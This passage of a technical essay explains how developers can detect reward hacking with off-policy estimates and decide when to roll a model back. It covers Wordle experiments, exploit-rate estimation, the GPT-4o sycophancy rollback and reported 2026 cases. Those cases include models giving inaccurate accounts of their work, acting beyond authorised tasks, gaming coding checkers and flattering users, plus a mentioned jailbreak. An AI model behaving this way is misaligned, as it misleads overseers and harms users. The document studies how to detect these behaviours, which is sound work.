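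The logging policy, a competent player that chose a random word 15% of the time, produced 2,000 games. The researcher used these games to make forward estimates of other policies' proxy scores, and had decided beforehand to trust an estimate only if its ESS share was above 0.05.

Seven attempts to produce a hacked policy with reinforcement learning failed, and several produced better players instead, because exploiting the proxy added only about 0.04 to the score. In the sixth attempt, the researcher added up the proxy over all turns, which increased the reward for long games. Games lengthened to six turns during training but were back to 3.75 by the end. Removing the KL penalty in the seventh attempt made no difference. The researcher finally obtained hacked policies by training the model to imitate a scripted player that pursued yellow tiles.

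| Policy | True score | Measured proxy | Estimated proxy | ESS share | Choices at the exploration floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign drift | 0.255 | 0.385–0.401 | 0.397–0.413 | 0.64 | 5% |
| Sixth attempt, not hacked | 0.287 | 0.382 | 0.396 | 0.48 | 2% |
| Degraded | 0.172 | 0.355 | 0.365 | 0.12 | 12% |
| Benign improver | 0.527 | 0.492 | 0.492 | 0.03 | 1% |
| Hacked, solves more games | 0.207 | 0.524 | 0.507 | 0.00 | 15% |
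| Hacked, mild training | 0.101 | 0.443 | 0.321 | 0.00 | 16% |
| Hacked, heavy training | 0.047 | 0.525 | 0.525 | 0.00 | 15% |

Without the random exploration, the logging policy had a true score of 0.256 and a proxy score of 0.396. The true scores come from several rounds of evaluation, so small differences between rows mean little.

The estimates were accurate to about 0.01 whenever the ESS share passed the threshold. But whether a policy passed depended on its distance from the logging policy, not on its quality. The best player in the table failed, and the degraded policy passed, though the researcher had expected it to fail too.

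The estimates for two of the hacked policies were also nearly right, but the third was wrong by 0.12, and the ESS was 0.00 for all three. Even correct estimates would have misled a developer who had only the proxy, because a score of 0.525 looks like a large improvement over the logging policy's 0.396.

One hacked policy would also have misled a developer who tracked the share of games solved. It solved 64.5% of its games, compared with 58% for the logging policy, but took longer to solve them, so its true score was lower. For the assistant, checking only that the formula runs could hide a similar loss if the formula gives wrong results a week later.

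Random exploration guaranteed coverage but did little for precision. Each word had a probability of at least about 0.001 (0.15 / 156). If another policy always chooses a word with this minimum probability, the weight is about 1,000 for that turn alone, and the weights multiply over the game. Running the baseline for a random 5% of whole tasks, as described earlier, limits the weight of an entire task to 20.

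Checking the average weight would have revealed the problem in at least one case. The average should be about 1, and it can't exceed the ESS share times the largest weight. For the hacked policy that solved more games, the largest weight was 64 and the ESS share rounded to 0.00, meaning it was below 0.005. The average weight was therefore below 0.32, so the 2,000 games lacked at least two thirds of that policy's behaviour.

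### Why weights alone cannot identify hacking

The hacked policies were also the furthest from the logging policy, so almost any measure of distance would have separated them from the benign drift. For a fairer test, the researcher looked for a benign policy at a similar distance, measured by the variance of the importance weights. Changing the drift policy's sampling temperature produced a match for only one hacked policy, the one that solved more games. At a temperature of 0.80, the ratio of the variances was 0.84, and the benign policy played better than the logging policy, with a true score of 0.347.

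The researcher then divided the log into 20 parts and calculated six diagnostics for both policies on each part. A diagnostic counted as specific to hacking only if it separated the policies and correlated more strongly with the estimated gap between proxy and true score than with the variance of the weights. The two correlations had to differ in size by at least 0.15.

| Diagnostic | Correlation with the gap | Required |
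|---|---|---|
| ESS | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| Share of total weight in the top 1% of games | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| Entropy of the weights | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| Largest weight | 0.25 | 1.07 |
| Variance of the weights | 0.10 | 1.15 |
| Estimated proxy score | 0.04 | 0.32 |

None of the six passed. Two could not have, because passing would have required a correlation above 1. The test was also weak because the researcher had to estimate the gap with the same unreliable weights that produced the ESS of 0.00.

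The first three diagnostics in the table separated the two policies perfectly, but this may only mean that the policies were poorly matched. If the weights have mean m and variance s², the ESS share is m² / (m² + s²). With similar variances, the policy with the lower ESS must have a lower mean weight, so the log contains less of its behaviour. The hacked policy was probably further from the logging policy than its variance suggested.

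The importance weights also give a general reason to expect a negative result, because they depend only on the two policies' probabilities and not on the true outcome. A shift from full to short answers produces the same weights whether short answers serve users better or worse.

The share of choices at the exploration floor, in the last column of the main table, looks more promising. It measures how often a policy picks words that the logging policy would choose only through random exploration. The share was 5% or less for every benign policy, including the improver that failed the ESS threshold, compared with 12% for the degraded policy and 15% or 16% for the hacked ones. The researcher proposes using it to prioritize policies for direct testing.

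However, the researcher did not build the two policies that could break the pattern, a hacked policy that uses only familiar words and a benign policy that prefers unfamiliar ones. The first seems quite possible for an assistant, because an earlier version may already have written flattering answers now and then. Another policy in the experiment also weakens the pattern, because it had 12% of its choices at the floor, like the degraded policy, yet repeated tests showed that its true score had hardly changed.

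### The hacked policy that failed replication

That policy imitated a scripted player that pursued yellow tiles for four turns and then solved the game normally. In its first evaluation, its proxy score was higher than the starting model's and its true score was 0.051 lower, so the researcher counted it as hacked.

The researcher later noticed that the policies had not played with the same secret words. One random number generator had chosen both the secret words and the guesses, so a policy that played longer games also changed the words that followed. The researcher corrected this and repeated the training twice. The true score changed by −0.002 and +0.002, and the researcher withdrew the claim.

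The starting model's true score was 0.297 in one round of evaluation and 0.245 in another. The model had not changed, so the difference of 0.052 was noise. Trying several recipes and keeping the one that passes makes a lucky result more likely, a problem known as the winner's curse. A developer comparing true outcomes should therefore replay the same requests through both models where possible, and confirm any drop on new data before attributing it to the update.

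The hacked policy that solved more games is the most interesting one in the experiment, but its result needs an independent replication. Its true score fell by 0.038 over 200 games, which is less than the fall that disappeared. It did worse than the starting model on 35% of the secret words and better on about 36%, so the score fell because its losses were larger on average than its gains. This evaluation did use the same words for both models. A second run of the same training gave identical results, but it used identical settings, so it could not show how much the results depend on chance.

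The study uses one small model, one logging policy, one random seed for the off-policy estimates, and hacked policies that all exploit the same proxy. Those policies learned by imitation, which may have pushed them towards more unusual words than reinforcement learning would have. Games last at most six turns.

The experiment tested only forward estimates, but a monitor would usually make a backward estimate from the hacked policy's own log, and the ESS of that estimate can be very different. A floor signal would also have to be reversed, to measure how often the baseline would choose responses that the current policy almost never gives. The experiment did not test this reversed signal either.

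### What closeness to the baseline guarantees

A high ESS can still be useful, because it limits how far the true outcome can have fallen. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) assumes that a reasonable proxy correlates with the true reward under the baseline's behaviour. It defines a policy trained on this proxy as hacked if its true reward is below the baseline's.

Their traffic example shows how the correlation can fail. Among ordinary drivers, higher average speeds go with shorter journey times, so average speed is a reasonable proxy. But a policy trained to maximise it made self-driving cars block the motorway's on-ramps. Motorway traffic sped up while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. Human drivers hardly ever do this, so the problem did not show up in the correlation under normal driving.

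Let c be the correlation between proxy and true reward under the baseline. Let Δproxy and Δtrue be the changes in average reward from the baseline to the current policy, each divided by the standard deviation of that reward under the baseline. If the current policy does only things that the baseline sometimes does, then

Δtrue ≥ (1/c) · [Δproxy − √((1 − c²) · χ²)]

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence of the current policy from the baseline.

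The proof takes three steps:

1. Standardise both rewards so that they have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 under the baseline. Call the results p for the proxy and t for the true reward.
2. Consider the difference p − ct, the part of the proxy that the true reward doesn't account for. It has an average of 0 and a variance of 1 − c² under the baseline.
3. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving to another policy can change the average of any quantity by at most its standard deviation times √χ². So Δproxy − cΔtrue is at most √((1 − c²) · χ²), and rearranging this gives the bound.

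For single-turn tasks, χ² equals 1/ESS − 1, where ESS is the forward estimate's effective sample size as a share of the total. A monitor normally reports the backward ESS, which measures the divergence in the opposite direction. But the developer can calculate this χ² from June's log by dividing the current policy's probability for each response by the baseline's, averaging these ratios and subtracting 1. In the running example, this gives 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 1/3 − 1 = 0.67, or a forward ESS share of 60%.

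Suppose both rewards have a standard deviation of 0.3 and a correlation of 0.7 under the baseline. The proxy rose by 0.08, so Δproxy is 0.27, and the bound gives

Δtrue ≥ (0.27 − 0.71 × 0.82) / 0.7 = −0.45

The true outcome may therefore have fallen by as much as 0.45 × 0.3 = 0.14, and in the example it fell by 0.08. With the same proxy gain, the developer would need a forward ESS share of at least 88% to rule out any fall. The table lists the proxy gain needed at other forward ESS shares, in standard deviations.

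| Forward ESS share | Gain needed if c = 0.5 | c = 0.7 | c = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| 60% | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.36 |
| 10% | 2.6 | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| 1% | 8.6 | 7.1 | 4.3 |

The bound is useful only after small updates. The baseline's proxy reward is 0.68 and the maximum is 1, so the largest possible gain is 0.32, or 1.07 standard deviations. With a correlation of 0.7, no possible gain can rule out a fall in true reward once the forward ESS share is below about 31%. For whole responses from a language model, a KL divergence of 5 nats would require a gain of almost nine standard deviations.

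A failed bound is not a sign of hacking either. Laidlaw and colleagues construct cases where a policy could improve both rewards, but the bound is not above zero for any policy. This fits the Wordle results, where the improver's ESS share of 0.03 would have made such a guarantee practically useless.

The developer also has to measure c, which requires true outcomes for a sample of the baseline's responses. A value measured in March may no longer hold for requests in June. If the developer raises the weight on user ratings, the proxy changes and the developer has to measure c again.

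In longer tasks, the theorem's χ² compares how often the two policies reach each situation and take each action there. This divergence is smaller than the one between whole episodes. Suppose a task has 20 turns with an expected squared weight of 1.05 per turn, and the policies' choices don't affect which situations come next. The divergence between whole episodes is 1.05²⁰ − 1 = 1.65, while the theorem's is only 0.05. If each situation includes the full conversation history, the theorem's divergence is about 0.74. A developer who has only the whole-episode ESS can still use it to get a valid but looser bound.

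Comparing the policies' choices turn by turn is an unreliable shortcut. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that similar action probabilities alone can't guarantee the true reward in tasks with several steps. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that tended to give slightly less insulin each time stayed close to the baseline by this measure, but the patient's glucose moved far outside the healthy range.

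Their training experiments support the theory. In the glucose task, the baseline's true reward was −72.6 (in thousands), and training on the proxy alone lowered it to −599. A penalty on the difference in action probabilities gave −73.4 at best, while a penalty on the chi-squared divergence of situations and actions gave −47.6. They also tested a language model, with a larger reward model as the true reward. Training without a penalty lowered that reward from 16.37 to 9.16, while training with a chi-squared penalty raised it to 16.94. The usual KL penalty gave 16.81, but results varied too much between runs to show which penalty is better.

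### Estimating exploits while they are rare

An average can also hide a hack that occurs in few responses. If one response in 1,000 exploits the scoring and scores 1 instead of 0.7, the average proxy reward rises by only 0.0003. Counting individual hacks is a better way to detect rare ones. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) defines a hack as a response whose proxy score is above one threshold while its true score is below another. For a program, the proxy score could come from the tests used in training and the true score from a more thorough set.

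EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tried to estimate the rate of such exploits during training, before they become common. Its researchers fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight language model, on coding problems whose checking programs had known weaknesses. They then used importance sampling to produce exploits on purpose:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the model on exploitative solutions that contain no reasoning.
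2. Let this copy reason about a problem, and keep the first few words of its reasoning.
3. Give those words to the original model as the start of its own reasoning, and see whether the solution it writes is an exploit.
4. Weight each exploit by the probability of those words under the original model, divided by their probability under the copy.

The researchers compared the results with the rates they measured by running the model normally.

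| Checkpoint in training | Estimated exploit rate | Measured rate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁴ | About 100,000 times too low |
| 15 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 4.5 × 10⁻³ | About 90,000 times too low |
| 44 | 0.012 | 0.066 | About 5 times too low |
| 76 | 1.4 | 0.35 | 4 times too high |
| 228 | 1.1 | 0.61 | Almost 2 times too high |

The first measured rate is uncertain because it comes from only a few exploits in roughly 10,000 attempts, but that uncertainty is tiny compared with the error in the first estimate. For a product with a million such requests a day, that estimate would predict one exploit a year, while the measured rate implies about 290 a day, so a low estimate does not prove safety.

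The method failed because it targeted the wrong kind of exploit. The copy's reasoning usually included an explicit intention to cheat. At checkpoint 15, however, the reasoning in 62.5% of the real exploits contained no words such as "exploit" or "bypass", and the model seemed to have found these exploits by accident. By checkpoint 44, this share had dropped to 16.7%, and the estimates were much closer.

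The trend in the estimates was more informative than their level. The researchers tried to predict from the first few checkpoints which kinds of exploit would later exceed a rate of 10%. When ranked by the slope of the estimates, all six that did so came above all ten cases that did not. Predictions that used reasoning written by another company's model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, were little better than chance.

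This prediction was easier than one in practice would be. The six positive cases all came from a model the researchers had trained on exploits, and most of the other cases came from models trained on different material. Training used supervised examples instead of reinforcement learning, and the researchers already knew which exploits to look for. EleutherAI calls the results promising but inconclusive. A developer could use a rising trend as a reason to inspect more responses, but would still need direct tests to measure the actual rate.

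### True outcomes that arrive weeks later

The assistant's true outcome arrives a month after the request, so a developer may be tempted to rely on the proxy until then. A positive correlation between the two can wrongly suggest that this is justified. *When Offline Evaluation Misleads* (Lee, Dash and colleagues, 2026) describes an online marketplace that sent each user one of five push notifications. The system trained on a signal from the same day, but the true outcome was whether the user made a purchase or took a similar step within 30 days.

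Users with a higher same-day signal were more likely to convert. But when Lee and colleagues compared the five messages, those with a higher average signal tended to have a lower average conversion rate (rank correlation of about −0.8). Measuring the signal over a longer period made the correlation positive.

The opening example could work in the same way. Among short answers and among full answers, those with higher ratings may hold up better. The overall correlation between ratings and how well answers hold up could then be positive even though short answers get higher ratings and hold up worse than full ones. A policy that shifts towards short answers would raise the proxy and lower the true outcome.

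Lee and colleagues reproduced this problem in a simulation. The correlation between the proxy and the true outcome was +0.77 across users but −1 across messages. Choosing the message with the highest proxy value halved the true outcome compared with choosing at random.

On a public dataset of forest types, they gradually distorted a proxy, and comparing averages gave a clearer warning than comparing individual cases. But the warning came late, as both correlations were positive, at 0.32 and 0.21, at a point when the policy was already 27% worse than the best fixed choice.

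The marketplace result is weak evidence because it involves only five messages. If their order were random, a correlation of −0.8 or lower would occur about 7% of the time. In a later test, a one-day signal again favoured messages that did poorly over 25 days. But the messages were nearly tied on the true outcome, and the test didn't improve overall results. Lee and colleagues say the decisive comparison would be an experiment that randomly assigns users to systems trained on different rewards, but they did not run one.

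The assistant's developer could make a similar check by treating each released version as an option. The developer would estimate each version's average proxy reward and average true outcome on requests from the same period, then check whether versions with higher proxy rewards also have better true outcomes. Five versions would give no more certainty than five messages, so a negative correlation would be a reason to investigate rather than proof of hacking.

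The delay also sets a minimum time for any alarm based on the true outcome. If the monitor needs ten days of requests and each outcome takes 30 days, the estimate is ready after 40 days. Ten times as much traffic would reduce this only to 31 days. By then the developer may have replaced the version. The developer has to keep the logged probabilities and version numbers until the outcomes arrive to be able to tell which update caused a fall.

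Predicting the final outcome from early signals would be faster, but the prediction could be precise and wrong. Lee and colleagues show this with clicks from ZOZOTOWN, an online fashion shop. The true click rate was 0.00420, but the direct method, which relies entirely on a reward model, gave a 95% interval of 0.00438 to 0.00474. Intervals based on importance weights were about 20 times as wide but contained the true rate.

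The relationship between early signals and final outcomes can also change. Lee and colleagues recommend repeating their check periodically, but call this "a coarse guard, not a drift monitor". Until the month is over, the developer can have people review a random sample of answers, which measures quality without relying on the proxy. Once the final outcomes arrive, the developer can check whether the reviewers' scores predicted them.

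## When to return to earlier reward weights

A developer who has confirmed that an update did harm still has to decide what to undo. "Rollback" can mean at least three actions, and a backward estimate evaluates only one of them.

### Three kinds of rollback

The quickest option is to redeploy the earlier model, the baseline policy, by loading the parameters saved in March. The backward estimate applies directly to this option because it estimates the reward that model would earn from June's users.

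The developer can also restore the earlier reward weights and train again. Suppose the developer trained the March model with weights of 0.8 for task success, 0.1 for user rating and 0.1 for brevity, then changed them to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for the update. Retraining with the March weights produces a third model, which has never answered a user and to which the estimate for the baseline does not apply.

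A partial adjustment moves the weights part of the way back, for example to 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. It makes sense when the update brought improvements the developer wants to keep, but it also requires training and produces an untested model.

### Why old weights may not restore the old policy

The outcome of training depends on the starting policy as well as the reward. The best policy under a KL penalty multiplies each response's original probability by exp(βr) and rescales the result. If the only possible responses are a short answer and a full answer, training therefore multiplies the odds of a full answer by a fixed factor.

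Suppose the original model gave both answers equally often, so the odds of a full answer were 1, and the March training multiplied those odds by 1.5. The baseline gives full answers with probability 1.5 / 2.5 = 0.6. The current policy gives them with probability 0.2, so its odds are 0.25. If the developer restores the March weights but continues training from the current policy, the new odds are 0.25 × 1.5 = 0.375, which is a probability of only 0.27.

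Starting again from the original model would give 0.6 if nothing else had changed. Doubling the KL penalty would reduce the factor from 1.5 to about 1.22 and the probability to 0.55, even with the same reward weights. A new judge model, or users who rate full answers differently, would also change the factor.

Chance also affects the result, because training uses a random sample of requests and responses. In the experiments by Ackermann and colleagues described earlier, repeated runs of the same method typically differed by two or three percentage points. A developer who retrains with old weights should therefore test the resulting model like any other new model.

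### Scoring existing policies under any weights

Reward weights can still be useful without retraining. Let c₁, c₂ and c₃ be the weights for task success, user rating and brevity, and let V₁, V₂ and V₃ be a policy's average scores on them. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so

V(π) = c₁V₁(π) + c₂V₂(π) + c₃V₃(π)

A policy's value is therefore linear in the reward weights. Once the developer has estimated the three components, they can score the same policy under other weights using only multiplication and addition. The same holds for discounted rewards over several turns if the weights stay constant. If the scoring rule is not a weighted sum, for example because a failed task sets the whole reward to zero, the developer instead has to apply the new rule to each record before averaging.

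In the earlier replay example, the baseline's components on June's requests were 0.72, 0.60 and 0.50, and the current policy's were 0.65, 0.80 and 0.50.

| Weights | Baseline | Current policy | Baseline's advantage | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 (March) | 0.686 | 0.650 | +0.036 | 0.011 |
| 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.674 | 0.665 | +0.009 | 0.020 |
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 (June) | 0.662 | 0.680 | −0.018 | 0.030 |

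With the weight on brevity fixed at 0.1, the baseline has the higher estimated reward whenever the weight on task success is above about 0.67. The uncertainty also depends on the weights, because the estimated user rating is much noisier than the replayed task success. If the components' errors are correlated, the developer has to include their covariances in the standard error.

Each policy looks better under the reward weights used to train it, so the developer needs the true outcome to determine which policy is better.

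The calculation also can't predict how a policy trained on other weights would behave. Training with the March weights might produce a model that scores 0.78 for task success, 0.35 for user rating and 0.40 for brevity. Its reward under those weights would be 0.699, higher than the baseline's 0.686, but users would like its answers far less.

The table shows that the baseline earns an estimated 0.686 under the March weights, so the best possible policy under those weights must earn at least that much, apart from estimation error. A training run might not find that policy.

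### Adjustable weights at DoorDash

DoorDash, a food-delivery company, can restore the old setting in its order-assignment system without retraining. An optimiser assigns orders to couriers, and one of its weights determines how much it favours fast delivery over combining several orders in one trip. According to *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning from Delayed Marketplace Feedback for Objective-Weight Adaptation*, a learned policy multiplies this weight by 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 or 1.2 for each store about every 20 seconds. A multiplier of 1.0 restores the static production baseline.

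The policy also has reward weights of its own. Training uses

reward = −(α × delivery time + β × excess courier time)

averaged over the deliveries in a region. Delivery time runs from the order to the drop-off. Excess courier time is the time from accepting an order to delivering it, minus the time a direct trip would take. Changing α or β requires retraining, while setting every multiplier to 1.0 takes effect at the next assignment.

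In the pre-launch test mentioned earlier, more reward weight on efficiency led to lower multipliers, and more weight on speed led to higher ones. The researchers chose α = 0.9 because it gave a balanced mix of actions. This test addresses the limit of linearity described above because it measures how new weights affect a trained policy.

The training data came from small random experiments. For two days, the system chose multipliers at random in 0.5% of regions, reselecting the regions every two hours. For another two days, it made half its choices at random and half with a first trained policy. The two rounds produced about 3.46 million records.

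The final policy always picks the multiplier with the highest predicted value, so its log has no random variation. A backward estimate from that log would lack coverage wherever the policy never chose 1.0. The first round of random data covers the baseline, but each choice of 1.0 has a weight of 5. A two-hour period contains about 360 decisions per store, and multiplying that many weights would make the estimate useless.

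DoorDash instead compared the two systems directly in a switchback experiment. Every two hours for two weeks, it randomly assigned about 4,000 regions to either the learned policy or the static weight.

| Measure | Static weight | Estimated effect of the learned policy | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders combined with others | 47.52% | +0.495 percentage points | below 0.001 |
| Courier active time | 1,163.0 s | −1.261 s | 0.019 |
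| Courier waiting time | 277.1 s | −0.856 s | 0.004 |
| Delivery time | 1,956.0 s | +0.972 s | 0.264 |
| Orders at least 20 minutes late | 2.09% | −0.012 percentage points | 0.237 |

The gains are small (courier active time fell by about 0.1%), but the experiment found no clear loss for customers. At dinner time, late orders fell by 0.037 percentage points (p = 0.040).

Linearity also lets us estimate the effect on reward. A delivery's direct travel time does not depend on the dispatch policy, so excess courier time should also fall by about 1.261 seconds. With α = 0.9, the estimated reward rises only if β is above 0.9 × 0.972 / 1.261 = 0.69. With β = 0.1, the estimated reward falls by about 0.75. The change in delivery time could easily be noise, so the experiment is stronger evidence for the efficiency gains than for a gain in the training reward.

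DoorDash monitors the distributions of actions and marketplace conditions with the drift charts described earlier. The paper recommends that such systems have rollback criteria but gives no thresholds. A language model has no equivalent of the neutral multiplier, because training has already built the effect of the reward weights into its parameters.

### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI had to replace the whole model when it reversed the April 2025 update to GPT-4o. The update combined a new reward signal based on user ratings with fresher data and changes to memory, among other changes. OpenAI had tested changes like these individually and found them beneficial, but believes they may together have made the model more sycophantic.

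Before the launch, offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in small A/B tests seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was "slightly" off, but nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and the deployment process had no specific test for it. OpenAI launched the update because of the positive user signals, and later called this the wrong decision.

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24 and finished on Friday. OpenAI watched early usage and user feedback over the next two days. By Sunday, it was clear that the model was not behaving as the company wanted. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model, to reduce the harm. On Monday, it began restoring the previous version of the model, a process that took about 24 hours.

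When GPT‑4o became sycophantic, OpenAI redeployed the earlier model first and changed the reward afterwards. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and was revising how it used feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction".

An off-policy estimate of user ratings would probably not have caught the problem, because the ratings themselves were misleading. A forward estimate before the launch would have tried to predict ratings that the A/B test measured directly, and those looked good. A backward estimate after the launch would have compared the same kind of ratings.

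Estimating each reward signal separately might have helped, because a rise in the total reward could have hidden a fall in the primary reward signal, whose influence the update had weakened. OpenAI has not published the separate scores, so this is a guess. If a judge model produces the signal, the developer can also compare the two models by replaying requests, without importance weights.

Long-term satisfaction depends on users, so an off-policy estimate of it could add information. But long-term satisfaction takes weeks to measure, and OpenAI began the rollback four days after the rollout started. The best chance of catching the problem before launch was to give both models the same requests and have people or a judge model score the answers for sycophancy. OpenAI said after the rollback that it was adding sycophancy evaluations to its deployment process.

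### A decision rule

The following rule combines the methods described so far. It is a proposal, and the thresholds in the examples are illustrations.

Let L be the lower limit of a confidence sequence for the baseline's advantage today, V_today(baseline) − V_today(current). Let K be the one-off loss from switching, in units of reward, and N the number of requests the assistant will answer before the next planned release. The loss per request is C = K / N, and a rollback is worthwhile if the baseline's advantage exceeds C.

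| What the developer finds | What to do |
|---|---|
| Severe harm observed directly | Stop it at once, without waiting for an estimate |
| Inadequate coverage | Run a small live test of the baseline |
| Adequate coverage, L above C, and the true outcome also favours the baseline | Redeploy the baseline |
| Adequate coverage, but L not above C | Keep the current policy and continue monitoring |
| Proxy reward and true outcome favour different policies | Apply the rule to the true outcome and correct the proxy |

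The running example illustrates a rollback. The current policy earns 0.64, and the baseline would earn an estimated 0.72. Suppose the lower limit for the difference is 0.05, the average weight is 1.01 and the ESS share is 50%. The true outcome also favours the baseline, by 0.62 to 0.54, as in the reward-hacking example.

Switching carries a penalty of 300 units of reward, which includes engineering work, errors during the changeover and the time users need to readjust. The assistant answers 1,000 requests a day, so it will answer 30,000 before the next release in 30 days. C is therefore 300 / 30,000 = 0.01, and the developer should redeploy the baseline. If the next release were only three days away and would fix the problem, C would be 300 / 3,000 = 0.10, and waiting would be better.

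In the earlier case where the current policy gives only short answers, both policies appear to earn 0.60, but the average weight of 0.4 shows the missing coverage. The developer therefore runs a live test that sends a random 5% of requests, or 50 a day, to the baseline.

The baseline's true value is 0.72. If individual rewards have a standard deviation of 0.2, about 22 baseline answers, collected in less than a day, would give an 80% chance of showing that the baseline's advantage exceeds the 0.01 loss from switching. If the true advantage were only 0.03, the test would need about 650 baseline answers, or 13 days. These figures assume a single planned check. The developer should also start measuring the true outcome for both groups, because the live test solves the coverage problem but not the problem of a bad proxy.

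An emergency may barely change the average reward. Suppose three users report that the assistant overwrote their workbooks, and the logs show that it issued the commands. The assistant has handled 50,000 requests since the update, so even if each incident lowered the reward by a full point, the average would fall by only 0.00006, too little for any monitor described here to detect.

The baseline handled 50,000 similar requests without such an incident. If both policies were equally dangerous, all three incidents would occur under the current policy with probability 0.5³ = 12.5%, so a test at the 5% level would not attribute them to the update. But the developer already knows that the assistant destroyed users' work. If one lost workbook does as much damage as 2,000 failed repairs, the harm averages 0.12 per request, twelve times the switching cost in the first example.

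The developer should disable the overwrite command immediately, then check whether the baseline could do the same thing, because redeploying the baseline helps only if it is safer. OpenAI similarly changed GPT-4o's system prompt before restoring the earlier model.

### Reasons to keep the current model

A rollback removes good changes along with bad ones. Restoring the earlier GPT-4o also removed any benefits from the update's changes to memory and data. A new correction can preserve more of an update, but it may make other behavior worse. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) reports that OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model in the free version of ChatGPT, on October 29, 2026 to give shorter and less flattering answers. The new version made more factual errors than its predecessor, released on October 7, on all six of OpenAI's measures.

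| Measure | October 7 version | October 29 version |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of health answers | 3,361 characters | 2,970 characters |
| HealthBench (health questions, adjusted for length) | 50.4 | 48.2 |
| HealthBench Hard | 27.2 | 22.8 |
| HealthBench Professional | 48.2 | 47.4 |
| MentalHealthBench | 51.73 | 48.68 |

The standard error for the new version's MentalHealthBench score is about 0.97. If the older score is equally uncertain, the drop is a little over twice the standard error of the difference. The cause could be shorter answers, less flattery or something else in the update, so the drop does not show what changing the reward weights alone would do. But it is a reason for developers to compare all the components after a correction. Returning to the August model, GPT-5.6 Luna, would not have solved the problem either, because its factual error rates were higher than those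 of both newer versions, according to Infobae.

An old policy may also be unsuited to present conditions. The backward estimate accounts for June's requests, but not for every later change to the product. The March model may be unable to use a tool added in May, or may lack safety training added since. The developer has to test the March model with June's tools and instructions before redeploying it.

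It also has to remain available. TechRadar's *ChatGPT-5.6 fans mourn model's demise as OpenAI confirms retirement date* quotes OpenAI as saying it generally retires models "two generations back" to free computing capacity. OpenAI set December 23, 2026 as the date for removing GPT-5.6 Sol from ChatGPT. Some users objected, and one planned to cancel a subscription. These comments don't show how common the reaction was, but K should account for such objections, since users who have come to rely on the June model may also object if the developer brings back the March one.

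Noise can also cause repeated switching. Suppose two policies are equally good, each week gives an independent estimate of their difference with a standard error of 0.01, and C is 0.01.

| Rule for switching | Average number of needless switches |
|---|---|
| The estimate favours the other policy | 26 a year |
| The estimated advantage exceeds C | 8 a year |
| The 95% lower bound on the advantage exceeds C | 1 in 5 years |

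The last rule responds more slowly to a real fall, but it prevents nearly all needless switches. A confidence sequence would be stricter still. The hacked Wordle policy that failed replication is another reason to confirm a result on new records before acting, unless the harm is severe. After a rollback, the developer should require equally strong evidence before bringing the newer policy back.

### Why laboratories withdrew or held back models in 2026

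In the best-documented cases from 2026, the decisions rested on safety tests, a demonstrated weakness or precaution. None of the accounts mentions an off-policy estimate of reward.

In June, Anthropic withdrew a deployed model, Claude Fable 5, and the related Mythos 5. Market Realist's *Why Was 'Fable 5' Banned?* reports that a US export-control directive of June 12 barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5, and that Anthropic removed it for everyone because it could not check users' nationality. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the technique revealed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find.

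Anthropic objected that a narrow potential jailbreak should not cause the recall of a model with hundreds of millions of users. Proportion also matters for the rule above. One confirmed case can justify acting immediately, but the developer still has to judge how severe the harm is and whether a smaller measure would prevent it.

*Anthropic's Fable 5 is back, and that's no fairy tale* (Schenck, 2026) reports that Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 on July 1. The model returned with a new filter that blocks sensitive requests, and Anthropic warned that the filter might also block some legitimate coding tasks (IBTimes UK, *'Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid'*). BridgeMind, a benchmarking group, said the model's debugging score had fallen from 86.2 to 25.9 because the safeguards often passed tasks to another model, but nobody had independently verified that result.

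In August, OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that internal evaluations could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, so OpenAI expanded its testing and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. It released the model on September 3 with stronger protections, as described in OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). The concern was what the model could do if somebody misused it or it acted without permission, and a higher average reward would not have addressed that.

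Later that month, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor model it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in the company's own tests and sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back.

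Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen 'GPT-6.1 Astra' Over Safety Failures* reports that GPT-6.1 Astra had overcome earlier problems with "model laziness" and that OpenAI planned to keep the base model for further reinforcement learning. This resembles a partial adjustment, because OpenAI would keep its existing work but change the training. The report does not say whether the reward weights would change.

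Before releasing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, OpenAI adjusted the models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests after their resistance to jailbreaks had worsened, according to a company statement quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Both models performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. An average over all the tests could have hidden that decline.

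Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in late November and delayed the early training of its next one by six weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay was proactive and that no particular safety or security risk had caused it.

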